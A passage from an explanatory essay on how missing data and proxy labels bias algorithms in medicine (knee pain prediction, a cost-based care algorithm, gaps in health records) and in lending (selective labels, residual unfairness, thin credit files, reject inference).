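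Critics reply that polygenic scores would mainly help people who already have better health care. In a 2024 study of heart disease, also cited by Pomales-Matos and colleagues, a score ranked a random patient with the disease above a random person without it 77 percent of the time for white Europeans and 66 percent of the time for people of African ancestry. Random guessing would achieve 50 percent. Martin and colleagues argue that this problem is harder to fix than a biased blood test. A laboratory can set a separate normal range for each group if healthy blood test results differ between them. Comparing patients only with others of similar ancestry corrects a polygenic score's average in the same way, but the ranking within the group remains unreliable. Some high-risk patients would get a reassuring result and might skip screening they need.

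Much of the disagreement is about whether a wider gap is bad in itself. A score that helps Europeans and harms nobody would widen the gap without leaving anyone worse off. However, spending on scores leaves less money for other care, and misplaced reassurance is harmful. Lewis and Green (2021), in *Polygenic risk scores in the clinic*, observe that it is unclear what clinical use should aim to maximise. Kaplan and Fullerton doubt that better scores would narrow health gaps much, and NHGRI notes that such gaps often stem from discrimination, which no score can correct.

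*Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores* presents ten scores chosen and tested specifically for use in diverse American patients. This selective approach seems better than a general ban or general adoption, because a score can be useful for one disease and nearly worthless for another in the same person. It does not show whether patients live longer or healthier lives as a result. A trial with 5,000 American veterans is now testing a prostate cancer risk model that researchers validated with All of Us data.

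## Pain and medical need that health records do not measure

More African volunteers would improve genetic risk scores, but health records can mislead even when they cover many people. A hospital may have thousands of records on a group of patients, none of which show how much pain those patients are in or how much care they need. Pain and need are hard to quantify, which is one of Ọnụọha's four reasons for a missing dataset. Hospitals and insurers therefore record something easier to measure, and programmers train models on that proxy.

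### The standard knee grade

Osteoarthritis of the knee affects about 10 percent of American men over 60 and 13 percent of women. Black patients report much more pain from it than white patients. Their knees might be in worse condition, or something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, might make the same damage hurt more. Which explanation is right affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy can only help with causes inside the knee.

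To test whether knee damage explains why Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, researchers need to measure the damage. They usually use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a score from 0 to 4 that a radiologist assigns after checking an X-ray for signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Doctors developed the grade in the 1950s by studying white British people. When later researchers compared Black and white patients with the same grade, most of the difference in pain remained, so it seemed to come from causes outside the knee, such as stress. But this follows only if the grade captures all the damage that causes pain. If it misses kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, doctors will blame stress for pain that they could have treated.

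### Training on the patient's answer

In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this possibility by training a neural network to predict patients' pain instead of the radiologist's grade. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper that uses the study as its main example, calls it novel because the researchers built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

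They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Its staff X-rayed participants' knees and asked how much each knee hurt during activities such as straightening it. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. According to slides on the National Academies website, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the patient's own experience of pain are much harder to find. Pain is difficult to verify, but hospitals could record it with a questionnaire as the Initiative did, so the difficulty of measuring it cannot fully explain why they seldom have such data.

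The network learned from 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 patients, and the researchers tested it on 1,295 others. They then compared its predictions with the standard grade by fitting this equation to the test patients:

pain score = a + b × severity + c × (1 for a Black patient, 0 for anyone else)

The size of c is the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients whose knees look equally damaged. When the researchers left severity out of the equation, the gap was 10.6 points. When they measured severity by the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, it was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 percent of the gap. When they used the network's prediction instead, the gap was 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 33 to 56 percent). The prediction also accounted for 32 percent of the gap between patients with lower and higher incomes, compared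 with 16 percent for the grade.

Pierson and colleagues then retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on sets of the same size that kept the Black patients and left out some of the others. The networks trained on diverse sets accounted for 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did, and the one trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much. Training on patients' reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade therefore helped even without Black patients in the data, and including them roughly doubled the benefit.

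### What the network may be detecting

One objection to training a neural network to predict reported pain from X-rays is that reported pain is subjective. Two people with the same damage may report different levels of pain because one is anxious or sleeps badly. This makes the training labels noisy, but the network's only input is the X-ray, so it can't learn the effects of anxiety or poor sleep unless something in the image is correlated with them.

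Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education*, cite evidence that deep learning models can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. If the knee network could also infer race and predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis, it would appear to account for the racial gap without having found any damage. Pierson's team checked this and found that the network predicted pain better than the standard grade within racial groups too, so it had learned more than race. The check doesn't show how much of the 43 percent might still come from recognising race. The network trained without Black patients is better evidence, because it couldn't have learned that Black patients report more pain, and it still accounted for over twice as much of the gap as the standard grade did.

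A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not identify everything the network detects. The features that radiologists usually record explain 73 percent of the variation in its predictions. The network also predicts individual patients' pain poorly. It explained 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grade.

The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative data, Black patients had about a fifth lower odds of having knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of taking opioids. Pierson and colleagues tried a rule that considers a knee for surgery if it has both severe pain and severe damage. Using the standard grade to measure damage, 11 percent of Black patients' knees qualified. Using the network's measure,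 set to classify the same number of knees as severe, 22 percent qualified. The study did not follow anyone through surgery, so it can't show whether the additional patients would have benefited.

### Ranking patients by cost

Medical need is even harder to define than pain, and American insurers and hospitals often use spending as a proxy for it. Many of them run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so software ranks patients to decide who should be considered for them. By industry estimates, companies apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

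Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum developed it. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th percentile were referred to their doctors for consideration.

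The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the patients' medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm's cost predictions were nearly unbiased, though. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and white patients with the same score cost $4,995. A company that checked only whether the cost predictions were accurate for each group would have found nothing wrong.

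### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Ann and Beth have the same illnesses and each needs $10,000 worth of care a year. Ann sees her doctors regularly and receives $9,000 worth. Beth has no car and can't take time off work, so she never reaches a doctor's office, and her only care is a $3,000 emergency visit. Each woman's recorded cost is

C = aN

Here N is the cost of the care a patient needs and a is the share of it that she receives, which is 0.9 for Ann and 0.3 for Beth. If nothing changes, an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give Ann a score of $9,000 and Beth a score of $3,000. If the programme accepts everyone above $8,000, it will accept Ann and reject Beth. To match Ann's score, Beth would have to be ill enough to need $30,000 of care.

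The data include Beth and record her costs accurately, but they don't record the care she needed and never received. Adding a thousand more patients like her would only give the algorithm better evidence that such patients cost $3,000.

In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest practical barriers such as transport, work and child care, along with distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them to a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which may mean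 that they often got care late. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, remark that inaccessible treatment is by definition cheaper.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same patients and kinds of input, again without race, and changed only the label. The table shows, in percentages, who was in the top 3 percent of scores under each algorithm. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

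| Predicted quantity | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that mainly wants to save money. But according to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review, these programmes help by preventing sudden deterioration and do not reduce costs overall, so cost is a questionable target even for the insurer.

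The study's better-known figure is that Black patients would make up 46.5 percent of those who automatically qualified, instead of 17.7 percent, if the disparity disappeared. To get this figure, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that is unavailable when an algorithm makes its predictions. The 26.7 percent in the table is closer to what changing the label could achieve in practice.

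Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of score.

The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, reports that the researchers offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms.

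Counting illnesses is better than counting dollars, but a count includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Beth never sees a doctor, her diabetes may not appear in her record either. The study may therefore have underestimated how much sicker the Black patients were.

### How an illness gets into the record

An illness appears in a health record only if the patient seeks care and reaches a clinic that keeps usable records, a doctor orders the right test, the patient takes it, and someone enters the diagnosis. Poorer patients can drop out at any of these steps.

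Many people who need care never reach a clinic. Zink, Luan and Chen (*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, 2024) studied 134,513 participants in All of Us. In the previous year, 42.9 percent had struggled to afford care and 34.6 percent had delayed it, for reasons such as cost, nervousness or being unable to take time off work. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, 2021) add that undocumented immigrants may stay away for fear of deportation. Visits recorded only on paper are also missing from the electronic data that models learn from, and the same paper cites a finding that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with electronic records.

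Patients who reach a doctor may still not get tested. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of studies from the United States, reports that patients from racial and ethnic minorities were less likely to receive diagnostic imaging. One study in the review found that non-white patients were also less likely to follow recommendations for further checks after a scan happened to show a spot on the lung.

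Billing and coding practices then influence what staff write down. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains that the effects of these steps overlap, so it is hard to isolate or correct any one of them. Software that flags unusual records doesn't help much either, because a record can look normal when the whole process that produced it was biased.

These gaps are data missing not at random. Doctors order tests when they suspect a problem, so the decision to test is evidence about the patient's health. Chen and colleagues describe a large study of three-year survival in which facts about the care process predicted survival better than patients' physiological measurements did. A model can therefore predict well partly by learning what doctors suspected, which is of little use for patients whom no doctor examined.

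### How missing diagnoses affect predictions

Zink and colleagues measured how much health records miss by comparing them with participants' own reports of their health. For 29 of 37 conditions, patients who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were significantly more likely to have a self-reported illness missing from their record. Among people who reported high blood pressure, 47 percent of those with poor access to care had no such diagnosis on record, compared with 41 percent of the others. Patients with poor access were missing 2.0 diagnoses on average, compared with 1.7 for the others.

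The records were therefore very incomplete for everyone, and access made a modest difference. Some diagnoses were probably in the files of clinics outside All of Us, and patients can be wrong about their own conditions.

The effect on predictions looked larger. Zink and colleagues trained a model on the health records to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4 percent of new cases among patients with good access to care, 58.2 percent among those who had struggled to afford care and 57.0 percent among those who had delayed it. Adding illnesses that patients reported themselves raised the figure for those who had struggled to afford care to 69.4 percent and largely closed the gap. Asking patients about their health is cheap compared with recruiting new ones, but most clinics don't collect the answers in a form a model could use.

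Only about 300 people in the sample developed diabetes, so these percentages are uncertain. The test also treated recorded diagnoses as the correct answers. If a patient had diabetes that no doctor had found, a prediction that she was healthy counted as correct. The model may therefore perform worse for people with poor access to care than the study could measure.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) tries to correct the labels. Its method treats the true stage of a disease as hidden and test results as evidence about it, so the lack of a diagnosis does not automatically count as good health. In simulations, the true number of cases in a group that doctors underdiagnosed was 1.34 times the number an ordinary model predicted. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02, and it still outperformed the ordinary model when some of its assumptions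 were false. The researchers also applied it to real kidney disease records, where the true number of cases is unknown.

### Health data in southern Africa

Data can also be missing for entire regions. Giancotti and colleagues cite reviews that found that more than half of the datasets used for clinical AI came from the United States or China, and that no public collection of clinical text with a reported origin came from Africa or Oceania.

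African clinics already use medical AI. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), an article by a researcher on the subject, describes a South African programme whose 33 mobile clinics had screened more than 450,000 people for tuberculosis by December 2024, using software that helps read chest X-rays. In Zimbabwe, similar software checks miners for silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust.

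According to the article, rural patients may be under-represented in health data because they have less access to care and their records are incomplete. People who move between provinces may have their medical history split across systems that do not connect. If a health ministry used such data to decide where to send nurses, a district with few working clinics could appear to have little illness.

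This warning comes from a conceptual analysis, which did not measure how many patients the software misses. The article recommends testing each tool on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, then adjusting it if it misses more cases in one setting than the other. Mobile clinics may also help by examining people who would otherwise have no X-ray on file.

### What medical AI companies disclose

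Doctors who want to know whether an AI device works for their patients can rarely find out whom the company tested it on. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6 percent of the devices' public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 0.9 percent reported any socioeconomic information.

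Reporting seems to have improved since then. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity in 15.5 percent of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and sex in 43.5 percent. Other counts found less reporting. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 95.5 percent of devices lacked demographic information about the people in their studies, and 91.3 percent lacked any assessment of bias. The FDA may have received details that the public summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see them.

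Academic journals are somewhat better at reporting patient demographics. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* finds that 58.6 percent of studies in leading eye journals between 2020 and 2023 reported sex or gender and 35.8 percent reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. Outsiders often cannot find the missing information because many clinical models use proprietary data, as *Gender and racial bias unveiled* points out. In radiology, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* argues that this lack of disclosure is a more basic obstacle than the shortage of statistical methods for detecting bias, since those methods require patients' demographic data.

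Better disclosure would expose products tested on too few women or Black patients, but not the fault in the cost algorithm, which had data on plenty of Black patients and predicted their costs accurately. To find that fault, a reviewer would have had to ask what the label measured. Few training courses teach people to do this. Giancotti and colleagues found that 29 of 36 health AI programmes at American universities advertised teaching on ethics, but only 8 advertised teaching on the limits of health data or how they are produced.

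### More patients or better labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels. They used seven datasets, two of them medical, and altered only the training data. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, as would happen in medical data if a doctor missed an illness.

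For the medical datasets, the table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in the share of sick patients that the model detected.

| Dataset and groups | Original data | Whole group removed | A fifth of its illnesses missed | All its illnesses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

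Failing to record a fifth of women's illnesses widened the gap more than removing every woman from the training data. Ceccon and colleagues also tested the two problems together. When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data made the gap slightly smaller in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs.

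Representation can still matter despite these results. Adding Black patients clearly improved the knee network. A model can learn what a diseased lung looks like from men and apply it to women, but a genetic marker may be informative in one population and nearly useless in another.

Wrong labels do the most harm when a model can predict which group a patient belongs to. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. The correct labels from the other group mostly made up for the errors when the model could not easily distinguish the groups, but a model that can distinguish them can learn a separate, less sensitive rule for the underdiagnosed group. Ceccon and colleagues found the same pattern, and a model could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly from their chest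 X-rays. Leaving sex or race out of the inputs therefore does little to prevent the harm.

A hospital that wants a model to work better for an underserved group should check the training labels before collecting more of that group's records, because the new records may be missing the same diagnoses.

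## Lending: rejected applicants and thin credit files

A lender cannot check whether it turned away good borrowers, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay or default on. Lenders therefore train their models on the people they approved, then use those models on everyone who applies. A related gap affects people who have borrowed so little that their credit files give a model almost no data.

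### How a credit model learns

A credit model, or scorecard, estimates the probability that an applicant will default, using facts such as existing debts and past late payments. It is trained on past loans, which the lender labels "good" if the borrower repaid and "bad" if not. The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk is below a cut-off. Once it sees whether they repay, it adds their loans to the training data for the next version, but rejected applicants never receive a label.

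Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in bail decisions, since a judge never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have fled. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers both labels that exist but stay hidden, such as an undiagnosed illness, and labels that never come to exist, such as a rejected applicant's repayment.

The gap also distorts testing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that kept retraining its model on the loans it had approved. When the model was tested on approved borrowers, about 1.4 percent of the loans it picked seemed likely to go bad. On a sample of all applicants, the figure was 21 percent. The first test was too easy because an earlier version of the model had already rejected most of the risky applicants.

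Missing outcomes also prolong the effects of past exclusion. For much of the twentieth century, American banks refused mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods, so families there could not build a record of mortgage payments. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) argue that unequal access to credit produces unequal credit records later, an effect they call "credit score hysteresis". This resembles the feedback loop in police records.

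### The price of finding out

A lender could learn some of the missing outcomes by approving applicants at random. Monedo, an online lender, did this with 1,967 applications in Spain. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked at Monedo at the time, analysed the results. Sixty-six percent of the randomly approved loans went bad, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had approved in the usual way.

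Learning from random loans is expensive. Elsewhere, the paper assumes a typical loan of $375 at 17.33 percent interest, with the lender losing half of what it is owed when a borrower defaults. On those terms, the lender would lose an average of about $80 per random loan, or roughly $158,000 for the whole sample.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how many reliable borrowers Monedo was rejecting. It had historically approved 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If 39 percent of approved applicants and 66 percent of all applicants were bad risks, then 73 to 84 percent of rejected applicants were bad risks, and the other 16 to 27 percent would have repaid. Monedo was right to be wary of the people it rejected, but it could not tell from its ordinary records which of them were reliable.

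A lender takes all the losses on bad test loans but gets only part of the benefit of testing. Good borrowers gain access to credit, and if the lender reports their payments to a credit bureau, competitors can see that they are safe and offer them better terms. This is the cost-benefit reason on Ọnụọha's list. *Learning by Doing* (Mendelson and Zhu, 2024) treats online lending as one case of how a firm should experiment step by step with customers it knows little about. But a lender acting in its own interest will make only as many test loans as raise its profit, which may be far fewer than rejected applicants would want.

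### An example with two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in each group would repay it. The lender approves 800 people in Group A, of whom 85 percent repay. It screens Group B more strictly and approves only 200, of whom 95 percent repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Approved | 800 | 200 |
| Approved and repaid | 680 | 190 |
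| Rejected, but would have repaid | 120 | 610 |

The records show 680 creditworthy people in Group A and 190 in Group B, but each group actually has 800. Nobody can work out the true numbers from the records alone. Group B's could be anywhere from 190, if none of its 800 rejected members would have repaid, to 990, if all of them would have.

The lender now builds a new model and wants it to meet a common fairness standard called equal opportunity, which requires the model to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group. The engineers must measure that share among past borrowers, because they don't know which rejected applicants were creditworthy. They choose a cut-off for each group that approves 90 percent of the people who repaid, which is 612 people in Group A and 171 in Group B.

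Suppose the old lender approved the highest scorers in each group, and the new model ranks people in the same order. Each new cut-off is then higher than the old one, because it excludes some people the lender used to approve, so the new rule also rejects everyone the lender used to reject. Among all creditworthy applicants, it approves 612 of 800 in Group A (76.5 percent) and 171 of 800 in Group B (21.4 percent). The rule meets the fairness standard exactly on the lender's records, but approval rates for all creditworthy applicants differ by 55 percentage points between the groups.

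### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed when this happens. For a group g and a cut-off θ, let F_g(θ) be the share of creditworthy people who score too low and so get wrongly rejected. The lender can calculate this share among past borrowers but not among all applicants. The difference is

Δ_g(θ) = F_g(θ) among past borrowers − F_g(θ) among all applicants

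If a rule makes the first of these shares equal for the two groups, the gap in approvals that remains among all creditworthy applicants is

Δ_A(θ_A) − Δ_B(θ_B)

In the example, Δ_A is 0.10 − 0.235 = −0.135 and Δ_B is 0.10 − 0.786 = −0.686, so the gap is 0.55. Group B's value is far below zero because the lender accepted only the group's highest scorers. The engineers conclude from those people that creditworthy members of Group B have very high scores, and set the cut-off too high for the rest of the group.

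Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". If past lenders gave one group less benefit of the doubt, a rule fitted to their records will tend to disadvantage that group again. This may not happen if lenders screened both groups in the same way, because the two differences can then cancel out.

They illustrated this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with fewer bank accounts and more missed payments. They considered rules that approved the same share of recorded repayers in each group. Whenever that share was between 58 and 95 percent, the rule still put the disadvantaged group at a disadvantage when measured across all applicants.

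They also found residual unfairness in New York police records. They trained a model to choose whom to search for weapons and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the rate stayed at 11 percent for non-Hispanic white people but rose to 14 percent for Black people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people. These figures are estimates because they rely on the assumption that the people police stopped resembled other residents of the same race and precinct.

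### What a lender can recover

*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) shows that what a lender can learn about all applicants from records of borrowers alone depends on how the lender made its past decisions.

If software made the approval decisions using only facts in the file, the lender can estimate the chance of repayment for applicants with a given set of facts. Among people with the same income and debts, for example, approval was unrelated to anything else that affects repayment, so those approved are representative of those rejected. In the terms of the first section, the outcomes are missing at random.

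Human decisions can make it impossible to learn from borrowers' records how rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a loan officer hears that a local factory is about to close and quietly turns down its workers, but the files don't mention the closure. Borrowers with the same recorded income will repay more often than those workers would have, so a model trained on the borrowers will overestimate repayment by applicants like the workers. The outcomes are missing not at random, and more records of the same kind won't help. The same problem arises when software makes a recommendation but a person decides. Goel and colleagues identify one exception, when the unrecorded fact affects repayment only through facts that are in the file.

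Even a lender that uses software may need to know each borrower's group. If employers are quicker to dismiss people from one group, its members may default more often than others with identical files. Goel and colleagues show that a lender can still estimate the chance of repayment correctly for each group separately, but that ignoring group membership gives a biased estimate. American lenders, however, are not allowed to ask most borrowers their race.

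If the lender deleted the rejected applications, it also can't recover the mix of people who applied, no matter who made the decisions. It then can't check even demographic parity, a simple fairness standard that compares groups' approval rates and doesn't require repayment outcomes. Goel and colleagues cite the German credit dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, as an example of data that includes only people who got loans. To measure the effect of such gaps, they deleted low-scoring people from the training data in two other datasets and kept the test data complete. With one fairness method, the groups' false positive rates differed by less than 1 percentage point in the training data and by 7 points in the test data.

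A lender that keeps every application can do better. Kallus and Zhou propose weighting each past borrower by the inverse of their chance of approval. If one in four applicants of a given kind got a loan, each borrower of that kind counts four times. This works only if approval depended on recorded facts and every kind of applicant had some chance of getting a loan. In the two-group example, the old lender approved nobody below its cut-off, so there are no borrowers below it to weight.

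Another tool for outcomes that are missing not at random is a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but had no influence of its own on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application and found no usable shadow variable in either. Most lenders probably have none either, because they approve people by predicting who will repay and will already have used any recorded fact that predicts repayment well.

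### Adults without a credit score

The people discussed so far had enough of a record for a lender to judge. In the United States, credit bureaus compile files on people's loans and payments, and scoring companies use these files to calculate credit scores. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, estimated that 25.9 million adults, or 11.0 percent, had no credit record in December 2010.

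Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, corrected that widely cited figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8 percent, just over half the original estimate. The original data had left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the bureau had wrongly counted them as having no credit record.

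The correction makes little difference to lenders because it mostly reclassified people from having no record to having one too old or too sparse to produce a score. It raised the estimated share of adults in 2010 with a record but no score from 8.3 to 12.7 percent, and lowered the total share without a score only from about 19 to 18 percent. By 2020, 2.7 percent of adults (7.0 million people) had no record and another 9.8 percent had a record but no score, for a total of one adult in eight. Kambara and Luce do not break the new figures down by race or income.

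### Less accurate scores

Many people's credit scores are based on very little information. Blattner and Nelson measured how much this matters, using the credit bureau TransUnion's files on 50 million anonymous consumers from 2009 to 2017. They linked the files to property records, information about lenders, and marketing data from which they inferred each person's race or ethnicity.

They also found a partial way around selective labels. People who are refused a mortgage may still have a credit card or a car loan, and more than 90 percent of the mortgage applicants had at least one other loan product. Blattner and Nelson counted an applicant as defaulting if any of these other debts became at least 90 days overdue in the two years after the application. This is a proxy for mortgage default, but it covers both rejected and approved applicants.

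One study measured the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, by its AUC, which is how often it ranked a random non-defaulter above a random defaulter. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest. R², the share of variation in default that the score explained, was 18 percent lower for minority applicants and 16 percent lower for low-income ones.

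Better models did little to narrow the gap between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained models on 364,979 applicants, using both a simple statistical method and more flexible machine learning with 219 facts from each credit file. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight made almost no difference.

Minority applicants' files were themselves less informative. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default or without a mortgage, both of which were more common among minority applicants. Such differences explained 46 to 53 percent of the accuracy gaps. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of these people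 have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any file.

### How noise leads to rejections

An inaccurate score is not necessarily too low. It can still reduce a group's approvals, because a sensible lender gives less weight to a score it cannot trust. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender estimates an applicant's quality as

x = (h s + h₀ μ) / (h + h₀)

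Here, s is what the score indicates about the applicant and μ is the average for the applicant's group. The score's precision, h, is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, and h₀ is larger when members of the group are more alike. The less precise the score, the closer the estimate is to the group's average.

Suppose the lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 60, the group's average is 50, and an applicant's score indicates 70. If h is 4 and h₀ is 1, the estimate is 66 and the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. An error that large divides h by 2.2², or 4.84, and lowers the estimate to 59, so the lender rejects an applicant with the same score. If the group's average is above the cut-off, noise has the opposite effect because it raises weak applicants' estimates.

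Blattner and Nelson used the full model to estimate the effect of making scores as precise for minority applicants as for others. The approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, from about 35 percent, closing roughly half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken rejections. Making low-income applicants' scores as precise as those of higher-income applicants would raise their approval rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

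These figures show how much lenders could gain from better information, but not whether any available dataset could supply it. The model also assumes that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are, which they might judge from how thin a file is. The other half of the approval gap would remain because the groups also differ in their estimated risk of default, a difference that may reflect discrimination in hiring and pay.

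### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Most earlier studies tested their methods only on approved borrowers, who don't represent the applicants lenders reject. Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference properly because Monedo had made loans to randomly chosen applicants.

Only four of the nine methods did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. Labelling them all as bad did worst, reducing the AUC from 0.798 to 0.668. The researchers' own method did best. It guesses labels only for the rejected applicants it is most confident about, adds more bad ones than good ones to the training data, retrains the model and repeats until the results stop improving. This raised the AUC to 0.817 and reduced the share of bad loans among those a selective lender would approve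 from 23.9 to 22.1 percent.

Guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid was more useful for testing a model than for training it. To estimate how a model would perform on all applicants, Kozodoi and colleagues combined the known outcomes of approved borrowers with many random guesses for rejected applicants, based on their existing scores. This reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. They calculated that better testing could add $29.27 to the profit on a $375 loan by helping the lender choose how many people to approve, compared with $2.97 from better training.

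These are gains for the lender, and the reported results do not separate applicants by race or income. A lender that discovers its loans are riskier than it thought may well approve fewer people. The method also requires the lender to keep rejected applicants' financial details, which Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge raises difficult questions of privacy and consumer protection. Reweighting requires these records too. Deleting a rejected application protects the applicant but also destroys evidence that could show whether the lender treated people like them unfairly.

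### Lending at random

Approving some applicants at random gives a lender real outcomes instead of guesses, and it may not need many of these loans. In the two-group example, suppose the lender randomly chooses 40 of the 800 people it would normally reject in Group B and approves them. Thirty repay, and the lender takes a loss on the other ten. It can then estimate that about 600 of the 800 would have repaid, which makes 790 creditworthy people in the group, give or take about 110. Without the test loans, the number could have been anywhere from 190 to 990.

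Banks have run such experiments for other purposes. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes how First Macro Bank, near Manila, used credit scores to assign three-month loans at random to owners of very small businesses. The aim was to learn how access to credit affected the borrowers, but a lender could use the same design to learn which borrowers repay.

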